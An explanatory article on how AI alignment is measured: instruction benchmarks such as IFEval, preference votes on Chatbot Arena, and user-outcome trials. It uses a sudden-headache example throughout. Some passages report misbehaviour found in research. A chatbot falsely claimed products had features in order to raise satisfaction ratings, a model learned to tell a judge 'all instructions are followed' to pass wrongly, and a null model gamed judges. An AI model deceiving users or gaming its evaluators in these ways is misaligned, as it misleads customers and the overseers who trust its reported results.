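# Measuring AI alignment at different target levels: instruction benchmarks, preference win rates and user-outcome studies

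## What an AI system can be aligned with, and three ways of measuring it

AI alignment research aims to make AI systems behave as people want, need or judge right. Much of it now concerns large language models, programs that learn from very large bodies of text to answer written requests, and the chatbots that companies build on them. Researchers test a chatbot's alignment by checking whether it carries out instructions, asking people which of two answers they prefer, or finding out whether its users end up better off than they would have been without it. A good result on any of these tests may lead someone to call the system aligned, although the results support different claims.

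To see the differences, suppose a person at home gets a sudden, severe headache and asks a chatbot for advice in under 100 words. This case adapts a scenario given to people in the United Kingdom in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026). The NHS page *Subarachnoid haemorrhage* lists an extremely painful headache that starts suddenly and does not go away as a main symptom of a rare type of stroke that causes bleeding on the brain. Anyone with such a headache should call 999, the British emergency number, immediately.

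### Six candidate targets

Before measuring alignment, people have to decide what the system should align with. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) lists six candidates that the philosopher Iason Gabriel distinguished in 2020. Gabriel mainly considers the case of one person dealing with one system, and the examples below are limited to that case.

| Target | The system does | How it can meet this target and miss the next |
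|---|---|---|
| Instructions | what the person tells it to do | It gives 60 words on preventing headaches. The person meant the headache they have now. |
| Expressed intentions | what the person means by the request | It gives a bare list of steps for this headache. Whenever the person has a choice, they pick warm answers that explain the cause. |
| Revealed preferences | what the person's choices show that they prefer | It gives a warm answer that blames stress. Had the person known what a sudden onset can mean, they would have wanted to hear about it. |
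| Informed (or ideal) preferences | what the person would want if they were rational and informed | The person knows the risk and would still rather meet a deadline than go to hospital, so it helps them to keep working. Their health requires the hospital. |
| Interests | what is best for the person, objectively speaking | It gets the person treated sooner by suggesting that they invent a symptom, and a sicker patient waits longer. |
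| Values | what it morally ought to do, as an individual or a society defines it | There is no further target. Which values, and who selects them, remain open. |

Researchers broadly agree that an AI system should not take every instruction literally. King Midas's wish that everything he touched turn to gold was granted literally, with results he did not intend. To act on what a person means, a system needs to understand language well, along with the habits and institutions that give a request its implied meaning. But *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) points out that intentions, like instructions and preferences, can be misinformed, irrational or unethical, in which case a system that promotes them will bring about bad results.

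In practice, developers rely heavily on preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard training method, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the chatbot to give answers that the second model scores highly. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) calls the general outlook "preferentist". On this view, a system is aligned with one person when it maximises the satisfaction of that person's preferences, and with many people when it does the same for their combined preferences. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) sets out the assumptions behind this view: that preferences represent human values adequately, that being rational means maximising the satisfaction of preferences, and that fitting a model to preference data is a sound way to make it safe.

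Aligning a system with the preferences that people's choices reveal has advantages. Choices are observable, economists have long studied them, and a system that attends to them can respond to a person without waiting for orders. *Position: Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2024) lists three objections in its table of Gabriel's targets: people prefer things that harm them, they have preferences about how others should behave, and they adapt their preferences to their circumstances. For example, someone who has learned to expect nothing from a hospital may choose the home remedy every time. Choices also reveal preferences only for situations people have actually faced. This is a problem in the headache example, because hardly anyone has made choices during a previous brain haemorrhage that a system could learn from.

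Informed preferences correct for a person's ignorance, but nobody can observe what a person would want under full information. Someone has to infer it by correcting the person's actual choices, which requires a theory of how to correct them. A fully informed person can also still want something harmful. Interests avoid both problems to some extent, because people disagree less about the core of well-being (health, security, education, autonomy, relationships) than about what a rational person should want. Appealing to interests still does not settle whose interests count or how to weigh one person's against another's.

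Gabriel favours values partly because principles can combine the other targets, for example by letting people direct a system as they like unless someone else would come to harm. He argues that people with different moral beliefs need a fair procedure for choosing principles more than they need a true moral theory. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) raises a doubt about negotiated standards of this general kind, because the procedure may endorse some parties' values even if they fall below an acceptable minimum. It therefore proposes setting a non-negotiable floor first.

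A system can meet a later target in the table without meeting an earlier one. For example, a 130-word answer that got the person into an ambulance would break the word limit but serve their interests very well.

### Three kinds of measurement

Suppose the chatbot gives this reply: "I'm sorry, that sounds miserable. A sudden strong headache is often a migraine, and stress or dehydration can set one off. Lie down in a dark, quiet room, sip some water and take paracetamol if you normally can. A cool cloth on your forehead may help. Most headaches ease within a few hours. If it is still there tomorrow, ring your GP. I hope you feel better soon."

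One way to assess the reply is to check a measurable feature of its text. A short program counts 68 words, so the reply passes. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) calls such instructions verifiable and contrasts them with requests such as "write with a funny tone", for which the standard is unclear. The program gives the same result every time and takes very little computation, but it checks only length, so it would also pass a 68-word reply on an unrelated subject.

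Another way is to ask someone to compare the reply with one from a different chatbot. Suppose a second chatbot answers, "Call 999 now. This could be a bleed on the brain. Do not drive yourself." Both replies stay within the limit. A reader could well choose the longer one, which is sympathetic, names a cause and suggests several things to do. A doctor would presumably choose the shorter one, so the result depends on who judges. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) introduced a public website that ranks models by votes of this kind.

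A vote for the better of two answers doesn't show whether either is acceptable. The website has a separate button for "both are bad", and in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) found that the two kinds of vote can follow different trends for pairs of models whose versions stayed fixed. In fourteen such pairs that voters judged often in both 2023 and 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. But across all the fixed pairs in the study, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend in 2024.

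The reader also judges a response before its consequences are known. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested how this affects the training of a chatbot that advised simulated customers, played by a larger language model, on which of three products to buy. Only the chatbot could see each product's features. A customer who bought nothing scored 0, and one whose purchase lacked the feature they needed scored −1. A customer who got the feature scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price they paid, so at most 1. Training on ratings given straight after the conversation raised satisfaction, but the average score fell below zero. In one example, the chatbot falsely claimed that products had the 8K resolution the customer wanted. When customers saw a simulated outcome of the purchase before rating the service, both satisfaction and scores rose.

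The chatbot trained on hindsight ratings also did better in an online study with human participants. The main experiments used simulated customers and models that are small by present standards, so they can't be used to estimate how often such a gap occurs in commercial chatbots. But they make it plausible that a rating given once the outcome is known is closer to an informed preference than a vote cast on reading the response.

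Researchers can also measure how a chatbot affects what a person does, decides, learns or feels afterwards, compared with what would have happened without it. If the person with the headache lies down in the dark while an artery bleeds, they are harmed in a way that the word count and the vote don't measure.

Checking a word count comes closest to measuring alignment with instructions, but it covers only the parts of instructions that a program can check. Comparing two responses comes closest to measuring alignment with revealed preferences, because it records a choice. However, the choice is between two texts, and the person choosing is often a paid rater who never had the problem that prompted the question. Measuring a change in someone's situation comes closest to measuring alignment with their interests, provided that the researchers pick a change that matters to the person, rather than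 something like minutes spent chatting.

None of these methods directly measures intentions, informed preferences or values. The text of a request does not fully determine what its writer meant. What a person would want with full information is hypothetical, and even people who give ratings with hindsight have only part of that information. Values concern what a system ought to do, which counting votes or recoveries cannot settle.

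Researchers already test models for values. Yao, Yi and colleagues (2023), in *From Instructions to Intrinsic Human Values*, divide alignment goals into instructions, preferences and values, and collect tests for each. Their tests for values include everyday moral situations with labelled answers, and questionnaires written for people, such as the World Values Survey, which researchers convert into multiple-choice items. These tests check or judge what a model writes about a moral question, and a model that picks the approved option may still tell someone with a haemorrhage to go to bed. Yao and colleagues also noted that the usefulness of the human questionnaires for models still needed investigation.

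*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023) divides evaluation slightly differently, into a system's capabilities, its interaction with people and its systemic impact. Assessing impact on a whole society requires evidence that studies of individual users do not provide.

### The counterfactual and the control group

One person's outcome would be weak evidence of the quality of the advice. NICE, which writes clinical guidance for the NHS, treats a "thunderclap" headache, one that peaks within one to five minutes, as a red flag in its summary *Aneurysmal subarachnoid haemorrhage*. It adds that most people with such a headache do not have this kind of haemorrhage. Most people who followed the bad advice would therefore escape its worst consequence, and some would no doubt be grateful for the advice.

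A person who stays at home after using the chatbot might have stayed there anyway. To measure the chatbot's effect, we need the counterfactual, which is what the same person would have done without it. Let Y₁ be 1 if the person goes to hospital after using the chatbot and 0 if they do not, and let Y₀ be the same for the case in which they never use it. The effect on that person is Y₁ − Y₀. Suppose the person stays at home after a soothing reply, so Y₁ = 0. If they would otherwise have called an ambulance, the effect is −1. If they would have gone to bed anyway, the effect is 0, and the chatbot only missed a chance to help. Nobody can observe both Y₁ and Y₀ for one person, because each person either uses the chatbot or does not.

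Comparing people who use chatbots with people who do not would not reliably fill the gap, because the two groups may already differ. Nesta, a British innovation foundation, gives the example of an optional job-training programme. Those who sign up are likely to be more motivated, and might have found work sooner anyway. With headaches, people in the worst pain might ring 999 at once, while people with milder pain type a question to a chatbot. The chatbot's users would then reach hospital less often than everyone else even if its advice were perfect.

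A randomised trial deals with this by letting chance decide who gets the chatbot. The Civil Service College's *Evidence-based Policymaking in Singapore* explains that two groups formed at random can be expected to have the same characteristics if they are large enough, with about the same mix of severe and mild pain and of anxious and stoical people. The control group, which doesn't get the chatbot, therefore shows how the other group would have done on average without it. The Behavioural Insights Team, a British policy unit, made the case for such trials in *Test, Learn, Adapt* and regards the randomly assigned control group as what distinguishes them from other kinds of evaluation.

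Suppose, using invented numbers, that 300 of 500 people with the chatbot choose the right medical service, compared with 320 of 500 people without it. The estimated effect is 60% − 64%, or minus four percentage points. Luck alone could easily produce this gap, because even if the chatbot made no difference, about one in five trials of this size would show a gap at least as wide. The estimate is also an average, so it can hide the fact that the chatbot helped some people and harmed others.

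The result of a user-outcome study depends heavily on what the control group does instead of using the chatbot. Its members may get no help, use a search engine or call a nurse, and the same chatbot can look useful compared with one of these and useless compared with another. Researchers also often record something quicker or cheaper to measure than the outcome they care about, such as which service a person says they would use. How far such a surrogate can be trusted is a separate problem.

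The soothing reply stays within the word limit, could win the comparison and may leave a person at home who should be in hospital. This constructed example shows only that the measurements can disagree about one answer. Across thousands of requests and dozens of models, the scores might still be correlated, perhaps because models that follow instructions carefully also tend to know more medicine. They might equally be unrelated, or agree in some settings and conflict in others. How well a high score at one level predicts results at another is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between pairs of measures.

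## IFEval: instructions that a program can check

IFEval is a benchmark (a standard test for comparing models) that researchers at Google released in November 2023. Each of its 541 prompts, or requests, contains at least one verifiable instruction, like the word limit in the headache example, and a short program tests whether the model's reply follows it.

### Building the prompts

Zhou and colleagues selected 25 types of instruction that they considered either easy to verify or common in practice. The types fall into nine groups.

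| Group | Number of types | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 4 | Use a given word a set number of times |
| Language | 1 | Write the whole reply in one named language |
| Length | 4 | Stay under a set number of words |
| Detectable content | 2 | Add a postscript |
| Detectable format | 6 | Use an exact number of bullet points |
| Combination | 2 | Repeat the request before answering it |
| Letter case | 3 | Write only in capitals |
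| Start and end | 2 | Finish with an exact phrase |
| Punctuation | 1 | Use no commas |

The simplest way to make prompts would be to add several of these instructions at random to a task such as "write an essay". Some prompts would then contradict themselves, for example by requiring five paragraphs in under 20 words. The prompts would also sound alike, so a model might do well only because it handles one particular phrasing.

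Zhou and colleagues therefore created the prompts in four steps. First, they added one to three randomly chosen instructions to the end of each basic task. Next, they showed a language model a few worked examples and used it to find illogical prompts, which they removed. They used a model in the same way to rephrase the remaining prompts. Finally, they read and edited every prompt by hand.

### Four scores from one set of replies

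IFEval produces four scores, because there are two ways of counting successes and two ways of checking a reply.

Instruction-level accuracy is the share of all verifiable instructions that the model follows. Prompt-level accuracy is the share of prompts in which it follows every instruction. Suppose three prompts contain one, two and three instructions, and the model breaks one instruction in the third prompt. It scores 83% by instruction (five of six) but 67% by prompt (two of three), because one broken instruction fails the whole prompt. Prompt-level accuracy is lower in the published results, but it can be higher if failures cluster. If the model broke all three instructions in the third prompt and no others, it would score 50% by instruction and still 67% by prompt.

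The strict check runs the program on the reply exactly as the model wrote it, which sometimes fails a reply that a person would accept. If the prompt says to end an email with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts that sentence in bold, the asterisks used for bold can prevent a match. To avoid such failures, the loose check also tries versions of the reply with the asterisks removed, the first line deleted (often something like "Sure, here it is:"), the last line deleted (often "Hope it helps."), or any combination of these edits. Counting the original, that makes eight versions, and the reply passes if any of them does. The loose check can also pass a reply wrongly, since one that is slightly too long may fit the limit once its first line is deleted. Zhou and colleagues therefore treat the loose score as a complement to the strict one.

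Zhou and colleagues first tested two models, using replies collected in August and November 2023. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 76.89% at prompt level under the strict check, and PaLM 2 S, a small Google model, scored 43.07%. The researchers advise against comparing the two directly because they differ so much in size. GPT-4's instruction-level loose score, from the same replies, was 85.37%, so an IFEval figure quoted without the name of the score is ambiguous by several points.

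### What the program does not read

One of the published prompts is a question about who built the first artificial ice rink. The response must include the name, location and year, and use fewer than 487 words. The answers in the sample reply are John Gamgee; London, England; and 1876.

Zhou and colleagues mark only the word limit as a verifiable instruction. The program counts about a dozen words and passes the reply. It does not check for the name, location and year entries, although the user asked for them just as explicitly. It also does not check whether the reply is about an ice rink or whether the man, city and date are right, so a short reply with all of these wrong would pass. An accurate 500-word history of the ice rink would fail because it exceeds the word limit.

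In *Evaluating Ill-Defined Tasks in Large Language Models*, Zhou and Shbita (2026) tested how many points a model can get without reading the prompts. They scored a dummy model that always outputs a fixed string such as "AAA". It got 17.55, close to the 19.72 of GPT-2, a much older OpenAI model. The string earns points because it contains no commas, is entirely in capitals and stays under any upper word limit. The trick can't produce a score anywhere near the nineties, but the scoring doesn't check whether a response makes sense.

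### Scores since 2023

By 2025 small models were passing GPT-4's original score on IFEval. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) describes the benchmark as quickly saturated, meaning that scores have bunched near the top, with many leading models above 80%, including some with as few as two billion parameters. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) also describes IFEval as saturated for frontier models, the most capable ones available, and reports 89.9% for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, averaged over strict and loose scoring.

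*The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) suggests that IFEval still had some headroom in May 2026. It predicts that the spread among the ten leading models will fall below 3 percentage points by December 2027, which implies that the spread was wider when the paper appeared. Both views are compatible with a benchmark that still separates a few top models but no longer distinguishes most of the others.

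A more serious worry than crowding is that developers train on the kinds of instruction that IFEval tests. Pyatkin and colleagues point to the technical report on Nemotron-4 340B, a large Nvidia model, which describes training data that combines synthetic requests with constraints from IFEval's list. Zhou and Shbita make a similar point about a training set for Tülu 3, an open family of models. An IFEval score cannot show whether a model that has practised 25 types of instruction has learned only those types or has learned to follow instructions more carefully in general.

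### New constraints and what training transfers

Pyatkin and colleagues built IFBench, which has 58 types of constraint that IFEval lacks, such as writing two statements for every question or including an exact number of numerals. They collected some of the constraints from people who use language models and wrote others to cover basic skills such as counting and copying. They attached the constraints to 300 real user requests that had not been released before, and human annotators checked that each constraint suited its request. A program scores the responses, as in IFEval.

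Leading models of the time, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50% on IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models have overfitted to IFEval, meaning they have learned its constraints and do not generalise well to others. The drop from their IFEval scores is weak evidence for this on its own, because IFBench is also meant to be harder. For example, writing two statements for every question would be difficult for a model even without training on IFEval's constraints.

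Their training experiments used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this method, a model writes several replies to a prompt, a program checks each one, and training makes the replies that pass more likely. The training constraints were IFEval's 25 types and 29 new ones, none of which appears in IFBench. An eight-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model rose from 81.1% to 92.2% on IFEval and from 25.5% to 44.6% on IFBench. Training on some constraints therefore helped with others, but the trained model still failed more than half of the IFBench prompts, while scoring well above the original GPT-4 on IFEval.

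Another experiment changed only the numbers in the instructions. For example, test prompts might have limits of between 1 and 20 sentences, while training prompts had limits of between 20 and 40. Models trained on ranges that didn't overlap with the test range scored consistently lower on IFEval than models trained on the same range as the test. We would not expect this gap if the models had simply learned to obey sentence limits. Training on a wider range that included the test's numbers worked about as well as training on the exact range, and often better, so more varied training seems to be part of the solution.

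Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following*, used 433 of IFEval's prompts for training and kept the other 108 for testing. They trained models on pairs of replies, one that satisfied the constraints and one that did not. The share of prompts with every constraint satisfied changed as follows:

| Model | IFEval, 108 held-out prompts | IFBench |
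|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 71.2% → 90.7% | 26.5% → 32.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 80.6% → 88.0% | 22.5% → 36.4% |

Most of the Qwen model's gain was on the constraint types it had been trained on. The Llama model gained more on new types than on those it had been trained on, perhaps partly because it had less room to improve on IFEval. Both models also improved by about four points on FollowBench, which tests broader instructions and is partly judged by a model.

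These experiments suggest that much of what models learn that raises their IFEval scores is specific to particular constraint types, and sometimes even to particular numbers, but part of it transfers to other constraints that a program can check. Transfer to looser instructions looks small. All the models had seven or eight billion parameters, so the proportions may well differ in larger ones.

### Instructions that go against habit

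Developers usually train chatbots on correct, well-organised answers. *Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) has 1,012 questions, half in English and half in Chinese, that require a different kind of answer. For example, a model must give ten pieces of fitness advice without a list or separate paragraphs, write code without comments, or get exactly half of a set of easy questions wrong.

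Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct, a large open model, came 5th on IFEval and 15th on this test. It scored 40.3% on the English questions, against 54.2% for the version that reasons at length before answering, and OpenAI's o3 had the top score, 75.7%. The authors do not claim that people often want such replies. They compare the questions to those in an IQ test, which are also unlike daily life but may still measure something useful.

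One of the eight categories mainly tests whether a model notices a mistake in the question. One question describes two workshops that make 36 and 40 televisions a day, and asks how many they make in 20 days. The answer is 1,520, but the four options run from 1,516 to 1,519. A model gets credit for pointing out the mistake, but not for picking an option. On Gabriel's list, this category is closer to what the person means than to what the person says. Models scored lowest in this category, and several that did well on code without comments scored below 30%. A single average over all eight categories therefore mixes two targets that can conflict.

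A program cannot easily score most of these questions, so Zhang and colleagues used language models as judges. After they picked the best judge for each category and revised its instructions, the judges matched human experts' scores 98% of the time on a validation set, up from 88%.

### Rubrics instead of programs

AdvancedIF, from He and colleagues at Meta, covers a wider range of requests. Experts wrote 1,645 conversations, many with instructions spread over several turns or placed in the system prompt, where a company gives its chatbot standing instructions. An expert also wrote a rubric for each conversation, a list of up to 20 yes-or-no criteria. One rubric requires five to eight hikes in the Ozarks, ordered from shortest to longest, with two trails from an earlier answer replaced. OpenAI's o3-mini judges whether a reply meets each criterion, and the reply passes only if it meets them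 all.

GPT-5 had the best average, 77.9%. It did better on complex single requests (86.9%) than on instructions carried over from earlier turns (73.9%) or set in the system prompt (72.8%). The writers kept only prompts on which some model had already failed, so these figures don't estimate how often GPT-5 fails ordinary users.

He et al. also trained Llama 4 Maverick against rubrics of this kind. Its average on AdvancedIF rose from 51.4% to 58.1%, but its IFEval score went from 89.9% to 90.0%, so a developer who looked only at IFEval would have seen almost no improvement.

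The wider coverage makes the check less certain. When He and colleagues compared o3-mini's verdicts with human labels, its F1 score was 0.723, where 1 means perfect agreement. In early training runs, the model being trained also learned to add remarks such as "all instructions are followed" to its replies, which led the judge to wrongly pass them, so the team had to add a criterion against such remarks. A good result on AdvancedIF still wouldn't show that the Ozark trails exist, because the prompt writers avoided prompts that overlap with tests of factual accuracy.

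### Does practice on constraints make answers worse?

It did in the experiments by Pyatkin and colleagues. The last column below is the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares replies to general requests with a reference model's replies.

| Model and training | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B, before constraint training | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Tülu 3 8B, rewarded for constraints only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
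| Tülu 3 8B, rewarded for constraints and preferences | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B base, rewarded for constraints only | 87.8 | 53.7 | 1.1 |

The Tülu model lost about a third of its win rate because it had come to prioritize the constraints over the task. It had not become less capable in general, since its scores on knowledge and mathematics tests fell by only one to two points. In an extreme case, a prompt posed a problem about the price of flowers and required certain keywords, a minimum length and highlighted passages. The printed reply is just the keywords in bold, repeated many times.

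Some loss of quality is unavoidable when a constraint is odd enough. For example, a tiramisu recipe that can't use any word twice will be worse than one that can. But this doesn't explain the fall on AlpacaEval 2, whose requests have no such constraints.

To limit the damage, Pyatkin and colleagues added a second reward. A reply that satisfied a constraint received a bonus if a model trained on human preferences scored it above a threshold, and a penalty if not. The change restored most of the win rate but lost most of the improvement on IFBench. The run used 1,100 training steps, so part of the difference may come from its length.

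The Qwen row is the clearest example of a high IFEval score alongside poor results on other tests. The model started as a base model, trained to continue text but not to act as a chatbot. After training on constraints, it scored 87.8% on IFEval, more than GPT-4 had in 2023. But the AlpacaEval judge preferred its replies in only about 1% of comparisons, and it solved only 15.3% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K.

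A judge model can also prefer a model that follows constraints less well. In *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, Han and Huang (2026) trained models on a carefully chosen tenth of a dataset. With Llama 3.1 8B and one of their two datasets, a judge model preferred the result to a model trained on the full dataset, with wins exceeding losses by 21.5% of the prompts. But the model trained on the tenth averaged 42.4% on IFEval, against 48.8% for the model trained on the full dataset. Training on the full dataset gave the best IFEval score in all four pairings of model and dataset. These results don't show whether IFEval scores still track users' votes across many different models.

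### The case for IFEval, and what 95% certifies

Despite these limits, researchers have good reasons to keep using IFEval. Like the word count in the headache example, its checks take little compute and give the same result each time. By contrast, Zhou and Shbita found that a judge model's scores on another benchmark, ComplexBench, varied by up to 2% when they changed only the random seed. Researchers can also break down IFEval results by instruction type and see, for example, that a model handles letter case well and length badly.

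IFEval also leaves no model judge for a model to fool. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) gives this as its reason for choosing IFEval, citing Zheng and colleagues, whose "null model" reached top scores on three benchmarks with model judges by giving the same irrelevant reply to every prompt. The "AAA" model, a rough counterpart for IFEval, scored less than 18, though nobody had optimised its string to pass. A check of form is also what a developer needs when replies must be in valid JSON (a data format that other programs can read) or under a character limit, since a reply in the wrong form may be useless however good its content.

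A model that scores high on IFEval after training on its constraint types, such as word limits, can still follow those constraints. But its score is weaker evidence that it will follow other instructions, and we can't safely assume it will follow the same constraints when they are worded differently. Zhou and Shbita cite a study by Dong and colleagues in which IFEval scores dropped by up to 61.8% after changes such as reordering the instructions or rephrasing the constraints.

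Suppose a model scores 95% at prompt level under the strict check, meaning that it passed every check in 514 of the 541 prompts. If these prompts are a fair sample of others written in the same way, the margin of error is about two percentage points either side. When the model receives a single English request of this kind, with instructions drawn from the 25 types, we can expect about 19 in 20 of its unedited replies to satisfy all the instructions that the program checks.

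## Chatbot Arena: ranking models by users' votes

A reply can pass every check in IFEval and still be one nobody would want. Chatbot Arena, a website that Chiang and colleagues launched in April 2023, ranks models by which answers its visitors prefer. The research organisation LMSYS ran the site at first. The site later became LMArena and has been called Arena since early 2026.

### From a question to a vote

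Suppose the person with the sudden headache takes their question to the site. They type it in their own words, as there are no set prompts. Answers from two models chosen by the platform appear side by side, labelled "Model A" and "Model B". If neither answer seems better, the person can continue the conversation. They then vote for one of the answers, call it a tie or mark both as bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so that a famous name can't influence the choice.

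Chiang and colleagues asked users to compare two answers because they doubted that so many different people would apply the same grading scale. Users can choose the better answer without agreeing on what seven out of ten means.

The leaderboard excludes some votes. The platform discards conversations in which the user tries to find out which model is answering, for instance by asking its name. LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025) puts these at less than 4% of votes. It also describes a filter that caps the number of votes on very common prompts, which removes about 10% of all votes. In September 2025 the company began removing votes from users whose voting patterns were statistically anomalous.

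### From votes to a rating

The simplest ranking would use each model's win rate, but a model could then climb by meeting weak opponents. Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model instead, a statistical method from 1952 that people also use to rate players in sports and online games. It gives each language model one number, its rating, and assumes that the gap between two ratings determines how often one model beats the other:

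P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

Here R_A and R_B are the two ratings. If A is 100 points ahead, the exponent is −100/400 = −0.25, and 10^(−0.25) is about 0.56. The expected win rate is therefore 1/1.56, or about 64%. Other gaps work out as follows:

| Rating gap | Expected win rate of the higher model |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 51% |
| 50 points | 57% |
| 100 points | 64% |
| 200 points | 76% |
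| 400 points | 91% |

A program estimates the ratings by finding the set that would make the observed votes most probable. If the site had only two models and one won 64 of their 100 battles, the best-fitting gap would be 100 points. With hundreds of models, the program fits all the ratings together and gives less weight to battles between models that the site often pairs.

The method can also compare models that have never been paired in a battle. If A beats B 64% of the time and B beats C 64% of the time, A's rating is 200 points above C's, so we should expect A to beat C in 76% of battles. This works only if preferences are roughly consistent. Because each model has a single rating, the ratings can't represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

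Each rating comes with a confidence interval, because a different sample of votes would have produced a slightly different rating. In Chiang and colleagues' ranking method, a model's rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. Suppose one model is at 1500, give or take 6 points, and another is at 1490, give or take 8. Their intervals overlap between 1494 and 1498, so both rank first if no other model's whole interval lies above either of theirs.

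### What the rating leaves out

A rating of 1400 is meaningful only relative to other models' ratings, because adding 200 points to every rating would leave all the predictions unchanged. The ratings could therefore stay the same even if every model started giving worse medical advice.

The "both are bad" button doesn't solve this. In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) fitted their own ratings the way Arena does and counted each such vote as a tie, with half a win for each model. More such votes draw the two models' ratings together but can't lower both. The growing share of "both are bad" votes that Chen and colleagues found in 2024 would therefore not show up as a general fall in ratings.

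Ratings also don't record how strongly people prefer an answer. An expected score of 64% could come from 64 wins and 36 losses, or from 28 wins and 72 ties. Suppose nine voters slightly prefer the soothing reply to the headache question, and the tenth, a doctor, votes against it because it might lead to someone's death. The soothing reply gets 90% of the votes, which corresponds to a rating lead of about 380 points.

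A win rate can hide a minority's preferences in the same way. A 64% win rate for model A over model B could mean that every voter prefers A on 64% of their questions. It could also mean that 64% of voters always prefer A and the other 36% always prefer B, in which case the higher-rated model is the wrong choice for that 36%.

Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026), in *Personalized Benchmarking*, used an early set of Arena votes to measure how far individual users' rankings depart from the overall ranking. They computed a separate ranking for each of the 115 users who had judged at least 25 battles. With Bradley-Terry ratings, the average rank correlation between a user's ranking and the overall ranking was 0.04, or almost no relationship. With Elo ratings, which come from chess and are updated after each battle, it was 0.43.

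Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that the overall ranking serves most users badly, but they had few votes from each user. Users had asked about 59 different questions each on average, and the ratings covered 20 models, so a typical model appeared in only about six of a user's battles. Chance alone would scramble a ranking based on so few votes. Bradley-Terry estimates are especially unstable here, because a model that has won all its battles has no finite best-fitting rating. The large gap between the two correlations, which came from the same votes, also suggests that much of the disagreement is noise, so although users' tastes surely differ, we can't determine from these data by how much.

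### Who votes, and what they can check

Arena's voters choose to visit the site, so they are not a representative sample of the public or even of chatbot users. By January 2024 about 90,000 users had cast 240,000 votes, fewer than three each on average. English accounted for 77% of conversations and Chinese for 5%, and the average conversation lasted 1.3 turns. The software developer Simon Willison described the voters as a large community of model enthusiasts in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (2025). That description may be less accurate now that the site has more than 10 million monthly users.

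Visitors ask about whatever they like, from programming to jokes, and many of the questions are easy. When the company introduced a category for expert-level prompts in November 2025, only 5.5% of all prompts qualified.

How well voters can judge an answer depends on the question. Someone who asks for a joke knows at once whether it is funny, and a programmer can run the code. Someone who asks about a headache can tell whether the reply is kind and clear, but probably doesn't know that a sudden onset may mean bleeding on the brain. Chiang and colleagues found that the crowd's votes agreed well with those of expert raters, so the votes aren't random. But when Wu and Aji, in *Style Over Substance*, gave crowd workers, experts and language models deliberately flawed answers to compare, answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or contained grammatical errors.

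The company accepts this weakness. In July 2026, when it launched a ranking that takes accuracy into account, Arena explained that checking claims by hand is slow, so votes may not always reflect whether an answer is correct. The new ranking combines votes with the share of claims that hold up against credible online sources. Users have to switch it on, and the standard leaderboard still uses only votes.

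### Style control

In 2024 GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, ranked surprisingly high, while Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than many people expected from using them. *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, August 2024) suggested that this was because people tend to vote for longer and more heavily formatted answers. It proposed style control, a statistical adjustment that estimates the effect of length and formatting and removes it from the ratings.

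The adjustment uses each answer's length in tokens (words or pieces of words) and its numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. For each of these four features, the program divides the difference between the two answers' values by the sum of those values. A difference of 20 tokens therefore counts for much more between short answers. For answers of 500 and 520 tokens, the result is 20/1,020, or 0.02, while for answers of 20 and 40 tokens it is 20/60, or 0.33.

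The program then adds these differences to the Bradley-Terry model:

log-odds that A wins = (strength of A − strength of B) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

Each z is the difference in one feature, rescaled so that its typical size is 1, and each coefficient γ measures how much that feature matters. The program estimates the coefficients and the models' strengths together from the same votes. It can separate the effect of length from a model's strength because the model's answers vary in length. If a model tends to beat the same opponent when its answer is longer and lose when it is shorter, the fit attributes part of its success to length.

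Length mattered far more than formatting. Huang and colleagues list the coefficients that the platform published in 2024: 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. A typical difference in length corresponded to about 43 points on the rating scale, enough to turn an even contest into a 56% win rate. A typical difference in any formatting feature corresponded to only 3 to 5 points.

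With style control on, GPT-4o-mini and xAI's Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On difficult prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place with the version of GPT-4o then in ChatGPT.

Style control has been the leaderboard's default view since May 2025, according to Huang and colleagues. The argument for it is that people use the ranking to find capable models, and without style control a developer can gain points just by making answers longer. The switch came shortly after two public disputes about the leaderboard, although it is unclear whether they prompted it. In August 2025, Arena returned its ranking of models with web search to ordinary Bradley-Terry ratings, without style control, because style affected votes differently there.

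A less obvious drawback of the adjustment is that a lead of 100 points no longer predicts how often one model beats the other on the site. It instead predicts how often the model would win if both answers had the same length and formatting, which they rarely do.

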